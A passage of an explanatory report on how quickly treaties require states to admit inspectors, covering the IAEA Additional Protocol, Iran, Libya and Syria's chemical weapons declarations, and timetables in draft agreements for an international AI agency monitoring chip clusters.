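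During the first 180 days, inspectors can use only part of their new access. From the day the Protocol takes effect, they can ask to enter any building on a known nuclear site. The state and the IAEA have 90 days to agree on any detailed procedures, but the IAEA doesn't have to wait for that agreement before asking for access. Mines, workshops and laboratories elsewhere are harder to reach before the state has listed them. The IAEA can ask to take environmental samples at an unlisted place, but only to resolve a question about information the state has provided, so it has little basis for asking if the state has not yet declared anything.

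The Protocol does not provide for a baseline inspection of the expanded declaration either. It forbids the IAEA to check the declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors choose particular places to visit. These visits are called complementary access.

### The argument over notice

The 1996 draft let inspectors already on a site enter its other buildings without notice, and required 24 hours' notice everywhere else. Japan and Belgium wanted 24 hours in all cases, Algeria 36, and Egypt and Syria 48. Some objections were practical, because the officials escorting the inspectors might not have a key to a building that held no nuclear material. The IAEA's staff replied that it would be unreasonable to tell an inspector who asked what was behind a door in the control room to come back the next day. They added that two hours' notice had been enough in field trials.

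The final text generally requires at least 24 hours' notice, but only two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, on a site where inspectors are already working. Of the governments that had asked for the most time, Egypt and Syria had not signed a Protocol by the end of 2025, and Algeria had signed one in 2018 but not brought it into force.

The Protocol also limits two other ways of delaying a visit. If a government does not reject an inspector within three months, it is considered to have accepted them. It must issue visas within a month of a request, and the visas must allow repeated entry for at least a year.

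### Why the broader conclusion takes years

For a state with only a safeguards agreement, the IAEA normally concludes each year that the declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful use. To do so, the IAEA must have found no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

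Even without delays, it would take more than a year for a state to appear in the IAEA's conclusions. If a state's Additional Protocol takes effect on 1 January 2027, its declaration is due by 30 June. The IAEA reports its conclusions for each year the following spring, so the earliest report that could include the state would come out in 2028.

In practice, reaching the broader conclusion takes much longer. Japan's Protocol took effect in December 1999, and the IAEA first drew the conclusion for Japan in 2004. Canada's took effect in September 2000, and its conclusion came in 2005. Both countries had large nuclear industries, but also decades of safeguards records and governments that wanted the result. South Africa waited at least five years after its Protocol took effect, and its conclusion came nearly 18 years after its weapons programme ended.

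The IAEA spends much of that time checking the declaration against earlier inspection results, satellite images, trade data and scientific publications. It then asks the state to explain anything that does not match. An answer may lead to another visit, more samples and a corrected declaration.

Some states wait indefinitely for the broader conclusion. According to Hiroshima for Peace, by June 2022 the IAEA had prepared inspection plans for 107 states that had both a safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force, and 37 of them still lacked the conclusion. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016) records only two states that received it for the first time that year.

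No treaty sets a deadline for the IAEA's broader conclusion that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, and this seems right. A deadline would force the IAEA to choose between drawing that conclusion on thin evidence and reporting that it could not, when the delay might only reflect a large nuclear industry or a slow laboratory. A deadline for the first complementary access would be more reasonable, but the Protocol does not set one.

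### Iran's two periods of early access

Article 17 also lets a state declare that it will apply the Protocol provisionally before it enters into force. Iran has twice accepted inspections under the Protocol without ratifying it.

Iran signed the Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003 and said it was already acting in accordance with it, according to the IAEA's *Iran Signs Additional Protocol on Nuclear Safeguards* (2003). Inspectors therefore did not have to wait for a vote in Iran's parliament. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) reports that Iran applied the Protocol "as if it were in force", submitting its declarations on time and giving access to locations. Inspectors used complementary access at three places in the few months before that report.

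On 4 February 2006, the IAEA's board called on Iran to ratify the Protocol and to keep acting under it in the meantime, and the director general reported the matter to the Security Council the same day. In a letter two days later, Iran said it was suspending the Protocol's provisions from that day, calling them voluntary and not legally binding. It also asked the IAEA to remove, by mid-February, any cameras and seals that went beyond Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement.

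The Security Council's resolutions between 2006 and 2010 did not restore inspectors' access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the resolutions required Iran to ratify the Protocol, but Iran did not comply with most of their provisions.

The second period came from the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, under which Iran agreed to apply the Protocol provisionally and to seek ratification some years later. Iran began doing so on 16 January 2016, the day the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering an end to the extra inspections, which the Arms Control Association describes as an attempt to make the United States move faster on sanctions relief. On 15 February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying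 the Protocol on 23 February (IAEA, 2021).

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 18 December 2003 | 16 January 2016 |
| Ended | 6 February 2006 | 23 February 2021 |
| Length | About 26 months | About 61 months |
| Notice before stopping | None | 8 days |

Iran's Additional Protocol was still not in force in March 2026, more than 22 years after signature, according to the IAEA (2026). Inspectors still had more than seven years of wider access under the Protocol, which they would not have had if access had depended on ratification.

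But Iran could also use the access as leverage, because it could threaten to end it without leaving any treaty. A state whose Protocol is in force cannot stop as easily, because the model text has no withdrawal clause and the state would in effect have to leave the NPT itself, with three months' notice. In 2021, Punja's *Iran suspends implementation of Additional Protocol, limits inspections of its nuclear programme* described Iran's halt as a violation of the nuclear deal, a political commitment that the United States had already abandoned.

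A treaty could reduce this risk by setting a fixed period for provisional application, or by requiring notice before a state ends it. Three months' notice would at least have given inspectors time to record what they would soon be unable to monitor.

### The 18 months in later treaties

Four regional treaties after Tlatelolco created nuclear-weapon-free zones, and all kept its 18-month limit for a safeguards agreement. The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, which bans the weapons, has the same limit. A majority of the world's governments adopted it in 2017, and it took effect on 22 January 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined.

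| Treaty | Safeguards agreement in force | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| South Pacific (Rarotonga, 1985) | 18 months after the treaty binds the state | Not required |
| Southeast Asia (Bangkok, 1995) | 18 months after the treaty binds the state | Not required |
| Africa (Pelindaba, 1996) | 18 months after the treaty binds the state | Not required |
| Central Asia (Semipalatinsk, 2006) | 18 months after the treaty's entry into force | Required by the same date |
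| Ban treaty (2017) | 18 months after the treaty binds the state | State must keep one it already has |

The later treaties improved the rule in one way, by counting the 18 months from a date that anyone can look up. The NPT counts them from the opening of negotiations, which nobody defined. The ban treaty still gives a state 180 days to open negotiations, but those days fall within the 18 months.

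Of the five regional nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties, only Central Asia's sets every member a deadline for bringing an Additional Protocol into force. The treaty entered into force on 21 March 2009, so the Protocols were due by 21 September 2010. Four of the treaty's five members already had one. Kyrgyzstan's took effect on 10 November 2011, nearly 14 months late.

The nuclear ban treaty first requires each state to tell the UN Secretary-General, within 30 days of becoming a party, whether it has or used to have nuclear weapons and whether another country keeps any on its territory. This declaration requires much less than the one for chemical weapons, since a state that answers no to every question need not list any nuclear material or sites.

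If a state without a safeguards agreement deposits its ratification of the ban treaty on 1 January 2027, the treaty binds it 90 days later, on 1 April. Its declaration is due by 1 May, it must open negotiations with the IAEA by 28 September, and the agreement must be in force by 1 October 2028. If it joined the NPT on the same day, the agreement would be due three months earlier. The example is almost hypothetical, because nearly every country without nuclear weapons already belongs to the NPT. South Sudan is an exception, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists it among the four states that had no safeguards agreement at the end of 2024.

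### Former nuclear-armed states

Under the ban treaty, a state that eliminates its nuclear weapons programme and then joins has the same deadlines of 180 days and 18 months as other states, but its safeguards agreement must also give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor takes this to mean at least a comprehensive agreement and a full Protocol. The requirements are stricter for a disarmed state than for one that never had nuclear weapons, which is sensible given the experience in South Africa, where inspectors had to reconstruct years of production.

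A state may also join while it still has weapons. It must then follow a plan to destroy them, and the treaty's members decided in 2022 to allow up to ten years for this. Negotiations with the IAEA on a safeguards agreement need not begin until the plan is complete, and the agreement then has up to 18 months to enter into force. A state bound from 1 April 2027 might not have an agreement in force until 1 October 2038. The plan must be verified and could include interim safeguards, but the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor notes that the treaty does not specify any. This is a serious omission, because material taken out of dismantled warheads would need monitoring from the first day.

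### Why the drafters kept 18 months

None of these treaties explains the figure. The South Pacific treaty was written before North Korea's deadline passed in 1987, but the later treaties' drafters knew what had happened there.

The later treaties most likely kept the 18-month limit for consistency with the NPT. Most members of the nuclear-weapon-free zones were also NPT parties or soon would be, and one safeguards agreement can satisfy both treaties. A limit of six months in one treaty and 18 in the other would have given a state two deadlines for the same agreement. The length of the limit also mattered less each year as more states concluded their agreements. By 2017 a shorter limit would have affected only a few governments, most of them with little or no nuclear material.

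Drafters may also have thought that a shorter deadline would not help. North Korea would presumably have ignored one too, and the experience in Iraq had given reformers good reason to work on inspectors' access first.

These reasons justify allowing 18 months for the agreement, but they do not justify waiting that long for a list of nuclear sites and material. The ban treaty's drafters could have followed the chemical weapons example and required that list in the 30-day declaration. A small state could have met the requirement with one page, while a state with an unsafeguarded reactor would have had to reveal it or lie well before its agreement was due.

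### A test ban system that must be ready first

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, gives new members no time to conclude a separate agreement. Article IV requires the verification system to be able to verify compliance when the treaty enters into force. The treaty plans a network of 337 stations and laboratories to monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. If a member suspects a test, it can request an on-site inspection. The executive council has 96 hours to decide, at least 30 of its 51 members must approve, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

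Verification is easier to prepare early under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty than under the NPT. Inspectors do not have to count a new member's nuclear material, and monitoring stations in other countries can detect a large explosion whether or not the state has joined. Most of the monitoring network already works, and it recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

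Thirty years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, its staff can practise on-site inspections but cannot carry one out, because the treaty has not entered into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, including North Korea, India and Pakistan, which have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

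## 2003–2026: Libya, Syria and inspections begun ahead of the deadline

Libya in 2003 and Syria in 2013 both admitted inspectors sooner than their treaties required. Both left some chemical weapons out of their declarations, and inspectors saw these weapons only after the governments that made the declarations fell.

### Libya opens its sites

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let international inspectors confirm that it had done so. Muammar Gaddafi's government had negotiated secretly with Britain and the United States for nine months and had already shown some of its sites to their experts.

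Libya had belonged to the NPT since 1975 and had had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1980, so the agency did not have to wait for it to join a treaty. But Libya had secretly bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, arrived with a team on 27 December 2003. Two days later Libya began acting as if an Additional Protocol were in force, much as Iran had just agreed to do. Libya's Protocol took legal effect only in August 2006, so inspectors had the wider access it grants more than two and a half years early.

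Libya deposited its instrument of accession to the CWC on 6 January 2004, became a party on 5 February and submitted its declaration on 5 March, one day before the deadline. By then, OPCW inspectors had watched Libya crush more than 3,000 empty aerial bombs. The declaration listed about 23 tonnes of mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, and some 1,300 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons.

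Getting rid of the mustard agent took much longer. Libya did not start destroying it until October 2010, and about half was left when the uprising against Gaddafi began four months later. In November 2011 the new government told the OPCW that it had found chemical weapons missing from the 2004 declaration. Inspectors examined them in January 2012 and confirmed that they included more mustard agent and several hundred artillery shells. The undeclared stock was small compared with the declared one, but it had stayed hidden for almost eight years in a country that other governments cited as a model of disarmament.

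### Syria joins in a fortnight

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Syria did not belong to the CWC. The United States prepared to bomb President Bashar al-Assad's forces. Syria joined the convention under American and Russian pressure to avoid the airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*.

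The OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) gives the dates for Syria. On 12 September Syria told the UN Secretary-General that it intended to apply the convention provisionally. On 14 September, the day the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate its weapons, Syria deposited its accession and declared that it would follow the convention's rules at once. No member objected. On 19 September it sent the OPCW the names and quantities of its chemicals, its types of munitions and the places where it kept or made them. Under the ordinary timetable Syria would have become a party on 14 October, with its declaration due by 13 November.

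On 27 September, the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a timetable far shorter than the convention's, at a meeting Syria attended as "a State not Party" (OPCW, 2013). The UN Security Council endorsed the timetable the same day in resolution 2118 and threatened further measures if Syria did not keep to it. Unlike Iran in 2006, Syria could not lawfully end its provisional application at will, because the resolution gave it a separate duty under the UN Charter to follow the timetable.

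| Duty | Deadline set on 27 September | Ordinary CWC timetable | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspections | 1 October 2013 | Soon after the declaration, due 13 November | Team in Damascus on 1 October |
| Detailed list of weapons and sites | 4 October | Part of the declaration | Submitted 4 October |
| Full declaration | 27 October | 13 November | Submitted 23 October |
| Inspection of every listed facility | 27 October | For production plants, 12 January to 11 February 2014 | 37 of 41 inspected by 22 October |
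| Destruction of production and filling equipment | 1 November | As soon as possible, in an order set by the Council | Equipment made unusable by the deadline |
| Elimination of all chemical weapons material and equipment | First half of 2014 | As soon as possible, in an order set by the Council | Last declared chemicals left Syria on 23 June 2014; destruction abroad took until January 2016 |

The Executive Council also gave inspectors an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites". If another member named a site that Syria had not listed, the inspectors had to visit it as soon as possible, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. On paper, this made it easier to reach a suspected site than through a challenge inspection. If the director-general reported a delay, the Council would meet within 24 hours. Its members added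 that these measures set no precedent.

### October and November 2013

The first team had 19 people. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Thirty-Third Meeting* (2013) and first monthly report date their arrival to 1 October, though one speech by the director-general gives 30 September. The team had to obtain a fuller account of the programme from Syria, inspect the sites Syria had listed and disable its production plants.

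By 16 October, two days after the convention took effect for Syria, inspectors had checked 11 sites and destroyed important equipment at six, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Mission Update* (2013). The OPCW's first monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2013), lists 41 declared facilities at 23 sites. Syria also declared about 1,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category of chemicals, mostly ingredients that soldiers would mix to make a warfare agent, as well as 290 tonnes of other chemicals and about 1,230 empty munitions. The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration* describes the declared total as a third larger than outsiders had assumed, which may have made the declaration look more candid than it was.

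The inspectors missed one of their own deadlines because fighting made two of the 23 sites too dangerous to visit by 27 October. They checked one remotely by instructing Syrian staff to film it with sealed cameras that recorded their position by satellite. The OPCW then confirmed where and when the pictures were taken. The building was badly damaged and had evidently been empty for a long time, as Syria had declared. Inspectors had still not visited the other site by 22 November, according to the OPCW's next report of the same title (2013), but Syria had moved its contents to places where inspectors could count them.

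Logistics were a bigger difficulty than the number of inspectors. Uzumcu, then the director-general, judged his existing staff sufficient for the first two months and brought back only two former employees. But the teams needed armoured vehicles, which the United States and several European governments supplied, and aircraft, which came from Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Uzumcu (2024) recalls that the UN wanted to lead the operation with the OPCW in support, while he wanted the reverse. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, proposed running it jointly. The two organisations set up their joint mission on 16 October, two weeks after inspectors had started work.

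As a result of the fast start, Syria lost its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a war, when its army could have used them or another armed group could have captured them. By May 2026 the OPCW had also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared by then.

### A declaration that kept growing

In October 2013 the inspectors found that what Syria had told them about the sites was correct. The first sign that Syria's declaration was incomplete came on 21 November, when Syria amended it only 29 days after submitting it. The amendment raised the number of munitions to about 1,260 and added information on chemicals and equipment that Syria had received for the programme between 1982 and 2010.

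Haste could explain an amendment like that, since Syria was compiling its records during a war and needed help from the OPCW's staff, but it does not explain the omission of four research and development facilities. The accelerated timetable made Syria declare only three weeks earlier, on 23 October instead of 13 November, and the amendments went on for more than a decade. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) counts 17 by September 2021, and the OPCW (2025) counts 20 by the end of 2024. Together they added those four facilities, a production plant, work on six warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions.

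From 2014, a group of OPCW specialists called the Declaration Assessment Team looked for gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declarations. It raised each one with the Syrian authorities as an "outstanding issue", which stayed open until they had explained it sufficiently. The team raised 26 issues and resolved seven in more than ten years. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

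The slow pace shows that the right to visit "any and all sites" achieved little without cooperation. Inspectors still had to know where to go and needed someone there to answer their questions. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at two sites of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the government body central to the programme. The OPCW completed 11 rounds in the next eight years, while the schedule implied about 16. In 2018 its inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites, Barzah. Six years later Syria had still not given them enough information to close the matter.

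Speed may have had a drawback here too. After Syria wrecked its production equipment in October 2013, nobody could examine a plant in working order to estimate how much it had made. This drawback was probably worth accepting, because the equipment could have made more sarin. A longer timetable could have allowed a few days at each plant for measurements and sampling before destruction began.

### Attacks after the declared stock had gone

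In April 2020 OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two of them with sarin. At the time of the attacks, Syria's declared stock had supposedly been gone for almost three years. As al-bab points out, Syria had either kept some sarin or started making it again. Either would have been a serious breach of the convention, but only keeping sarin would mean that the 2013 declaration was false from the start.

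Other findings concern chlorine attacks, including one on Saraqib in February 2018 that Syria's foreign ministry called "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. In January 2026, investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

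Chlorine attacks are weaker evidence about the declaration. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that appears on none of the convention's schedules, and a state has to declare it only if it intends to use it as a weapon. An air force could therefore buy cylinders in 2016 without ever having hidden a stock in 2013. Sarin has no such innocent source. (The government was not the only user of chemical weapons in the war either. The OPCW also found that the Islamic State group had fired mustard agent at the town of Marea in 2015.)

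In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the convention's members suspended several of Syria's rights, with no visible effect on its declaration.

### What inspectors have found since December 2024

Assad fled the country on 8 December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate, and the OPCW has been sending teams to Syria since March 2025. Under Assad, Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) cites information that more than 100 others may have been involved.

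By May 2026 the teams had visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples. Buried barrels contained two warfare agents. The authorities handed over 37 boxes of documents, and former weapons scientists described in interviews parts of the programme that Syria had never declared. At one place near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the authorities reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

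The most important discovery came in May 2026, when a team searching undeclared sites in central Syria and near the coast found dozens of chemical munitions. Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to "Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons" in *Hürriyet Daily News*. The bombs resembled those used at Ltamenah in 2017, and the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

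Syria amended its declaration again in June, adding a production plant, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and the two places where it was storing the finds, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW supervision since 2014. Most recently, in early November, a team identified what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, Ibrahim reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

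According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*, a British diplomat told the Security Council that the May discovery disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014. The claim was almost certainly false, but the sarin attacks of 2017 are better evidence of that, because the empty bombs could have been in storage since before 2013. The discovery does show that Syria failed to declare the bombs.

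They also weaken Russia's account of the dispute. Its representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that the OPCW's staff had artificially dragged out the Syrian case for more than ten years, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). But the staff had been asking about undeclared munitions, among other things, all along.

Even a willing government may be unable to account for all its chemical weapons. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he doubts a completely accurate declaration is possible, partly because of Israeli airstrikes (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). In March 2026, the OPCW had to withdraw its staff and suspend its work in Syria for security reasons. At the pace of the first 14 months, visiting 100 suspected locations would take almost six years, though in November the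 OPCW and Syrian ministers agreed to speed up.

### The conditions for a fast start

The threat of force explains much of Syria's haste in 2013. It worked best for steps that outsiders could see and count, such as joining the treaty, admitting inspectors and loading the declared chemicals onto ships. It was much less useful for getting a complete declaration, because nobody could tell Assad exactly what he had left out. After further chemical attacks, the United States struck Syrian military sites in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018, but Syria still did not supply the missing declarations.

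Agreement between the United States and Russia was just as important, but it did not last. In 2013 Russia helped push Syria, its ally, into the convention and voted for the Security Council's threat of further measures. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria. After that, Assad had little reason to fear that the Security Council would punish an incomplete declaration.

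Libya's case had more to do with a bargain. Gaddafi had been working for years to end sanctions and isolation, and people still disagree about how far the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 hurried him. As part of the bargain, he gave quick access to the things he chose to reveal, but he evidently judged that he could keep a few hundred shells without losing the deal.

Neither operation could have started so quickly without an existing agency. In 2013 the OPCW had 16 years of experience, trained inspectors it could send within four days of the decision, and members willing to pay. Funding for destroying the Syrian weapons alone totaled more than 48 million euros in 2013 and 2014.

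Copying the Syrian timetable's early deadline for a short list of weapons and sites would take far less pressure than copying the rest of it. Syria produced a usable list five days after depositing its accession, and inspectors worked from it for three weeks before the formal declaration arrived, so such a deadline is practical even for a country at war. The list also gives inspectors an early account to compare with the state's later statements.

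## 2023–2026: timetables in proposals for an AI agency

No international agency has the power to inspect AI data centres, so no state has a deadline for admitting AI inspectors. Researchers have drafted agreements that would create such an agency, and one of the drafts has a fairly detailed timetable. Governments have not yet drafted an agreement of this kind. At the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

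Guterres called for the framework within a year but set no date for checking whether states comply with it. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments also need common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He urged them to use two existing UN bodies, neither of which is an inspectorate: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, and a scientific panel, which gives them all the same evidence.

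Even a year for the framework is ambitious. The United States and the Soviet Union took almost two and a half years to get from the first American draft of the NPT to a complete text, and they already had the IAEA to carry out inspections. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to hold governments to the date.

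### Drafts that set no date for inspections

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the number used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be. Each party would have to report the size and location of its large concentrations of AI hardware, and negotiate in good faith on a protocol letting independent evaluators investigate inside its borders. The treaty sets no deadline for either duty. It also leaves the creation of an agency to further talks, so at first there might be nobody to receive the reports.

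Miotti does give dates for the legal steps. The treaty takes effect 60 days after the second ratification and, like the CWC, binds a later joiner on the 30th day after deposit. If a state deposited on 1 January 2027, the ban would apply to it from 31 January. Under the CWC, that state would have to make its declaration by 2 March. Under Miotti's treaty, it could still be discussing inspections years later, and the other members would struggle to prove bad faith. The NPT's 18-month deadline is stricter than this.

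Miotti offers the text as a template, and the parties could add the missing dates at the yearly conference it provides for. By then, though, they would be asking states that had already joined without inspections to accept them.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in five phases:

1. Government AI safety institutes test a new generation of leading models during 2025.
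2. The institutes build a network for sharing data and methods.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at a series of AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance, at first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and later by trying out remote monitoring of chips.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Only the first phase of Belfield's proposal has a date. Belfield calls inspections "clearly a long-term goal" and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model inspection agreement.

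That comparison is weaker than it looks. The IAEA was inspecting individual reactors well before it had the model agreement, and it could hardly have written one for whole countries before a treaty required it. After the NPT entered into force in March 1970, the IAEA's committee finished the text in about 13 months. The thirteen years mostly reflect how long governments took to accept inspections of whole countries. That delay is a real obstacle, but an agency does not need that long to prepare.

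Belfield has a better reason for putting inspections last. Companies worry about trade secrets, which is why the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Belfield therefore suggests very narrow visits, in which inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. These inspections can't begin until the remote monitoring exists. An agency willing to send people to watch the data centres instead could start sooner.

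### Phases for the agency and phases for a member

Belfield's phases describe how an agency would develop, and they apply to all its members at once. A state that joined during the second phase would receive no inspectors because the agency would have none, while a state that joined after the fifth phase could receive them immediately. An agency that already inspects all its other members has to decide separately whether to give a new member extra time.

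The CWC contains both kinds of deadline. The fourth-year start for inspecting ordinary chemical plants applied to all members at once, while each new member has three months after joining before the first inspection of a weapons production plant.

Belfield makes one proposal that would affect the timing for an individual state. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", participating countries would not export the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. This copies the NPT's ban on supplying nuclear material without safeguards. It could get a state to its first assessment faster than a legal deadline would, because chips go out of date within a few years and a country that wants to compete has to keep buying them.

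As with the NPT, the pressure works only on importers, so it would have little effect on a country with a large stock of chips or its own chip factories. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, which would leave one of the two leading AI powers outside the inspections.

### 120 days to register the chips

The most detailed timetable comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²²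 and 10²⁴ FLOP.

The timetable applies to "covered chip clusters", which the draft defines as sets of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft exempts smaller sets because 16 H100s would need two years to reach the prohibited level. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party must gather all its covered clusters into declared facilities and give the coalition's technical body a register of them that lists the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers.

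Scher and colleagues used the CWC as one of their models, but some of the draft's periods are shorter than the convention's and others are longer:

| Duty | Draft AI agreement | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | 120 days after entry into force | 30 days after the convention binds the state |
| Regular update | Every 90 days | Every year, for relevant industry |
| Answer to another member's question | 5 days | 10 days |
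| Access to a suspected site | 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection | As little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors land |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 90 days |

The draft allows four times as long as the CWC for the first declaration, though many of the CWC's members missed their 30 days.

The ban on large training runs has no grace period, and inspections can start before day 120. While a government is gathering its chips, other parties may inspect sites, check documents and accompany the chips when they move. A party must also give 14 days' notice before transferring any AI chips, and the technical body must approve the transfer. These rules are sensible because a state moving thousands of chips around the country has an obvious opportunity to hide some.

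However, continuous monitoring of chip use applies only at declared clusters, so a state that declares on the last day could avoid it for four months. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s could complete a prohibited training run in little more than a day, and 100 could do it in 117 days. Almost any cluster of 100 or more could therefore finish an illegal run before its owner had to register the cluster. The other parties would have to detect the run through intelligence, informers or an inspection during the move.

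The 120 days also cover two tasks of very different difficulty. According to the commentary on the draft, authorities could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, but gathering the chips could take longer because the receiving facilities might need new buildings. A government could list its biggest data centres in the first fortnight and still need a year for construction, so a single deadline is either too long for the first task or too short for the second. An appendix also allows up to two years for registering the smallest clusters, which conflicts with the 120-day rule.

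A register submitted promptly and honestly could still be incomplete. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Investigators could not trace those chips to their present owners through the official buyers in the sales records, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are. The draft relies on satellites, interviews, whistleblowers and continuing inspections to establish that a register is complete, and sets no deadline for doing so.

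### When the 120 days start for a later member

The 120 days run from "the Agreement entering into force". None of the draft's 15 articles covers ratification, accession or entry into force, so the draft does not specify what happens when a country joins later. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about superintelligence, has the same deadlines and the same gap. Its writers concede in the introduction that they are "not well-versed in international law".

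If the agreement took effect on 1 January 2028, the first parties would have until 30 April that year. A country that joined on 1 January 2030 would already be 20 months past that deadline. One could read the draft as giving that country its own 120 days, until 1 May 2030. But another paragraph of the same article requires every party to keep its clusters in declared facilities and gives no time limit. Taken literally, that would require the country to have declared and consolidated everything on the day it joined.

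The second reading is harsh but not absurd. The NPT similarly requires a late joiner to have opened negotiations by the day it deposits its instrument. A country could prepare its register and move its chips before joining, though the coalition would normally refuse to sell it more in the meantime. But the newcomer might claim the generous reading and the other members the strict one, and the chips would go unmonitored while they argued.

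The drafters could remove the doubt by counting the 120 days from the agreement's entry into force "for that party". The CWC has such a rule, and so does Miotti's treaty for its own obligations.

The gap matters most for a country that built up a large stock of chips before joining. The technical body would already be tracking any chips the country bought after joining, since the draft requires monitoring from the factory onwards. For the older stock, it would depend entirely on the country's own register. The countries that join first would also know much more about one another than about a latecomer. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages for reaching and using the agreement. In the first three, the United States and China exchange confidential lists of data centre locations and test ways of verifying chip use. The agreement itself is the fourth stage, so a country that joined in 2030 would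 have missed these exchanges and tests.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status could keep it from joining in the ordinary way. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan would then have no accession date from which to count the deadline for starting inspections, so the arrangement with Taiwan would have to set its own date.

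### Twenty-four hours for a suspected site

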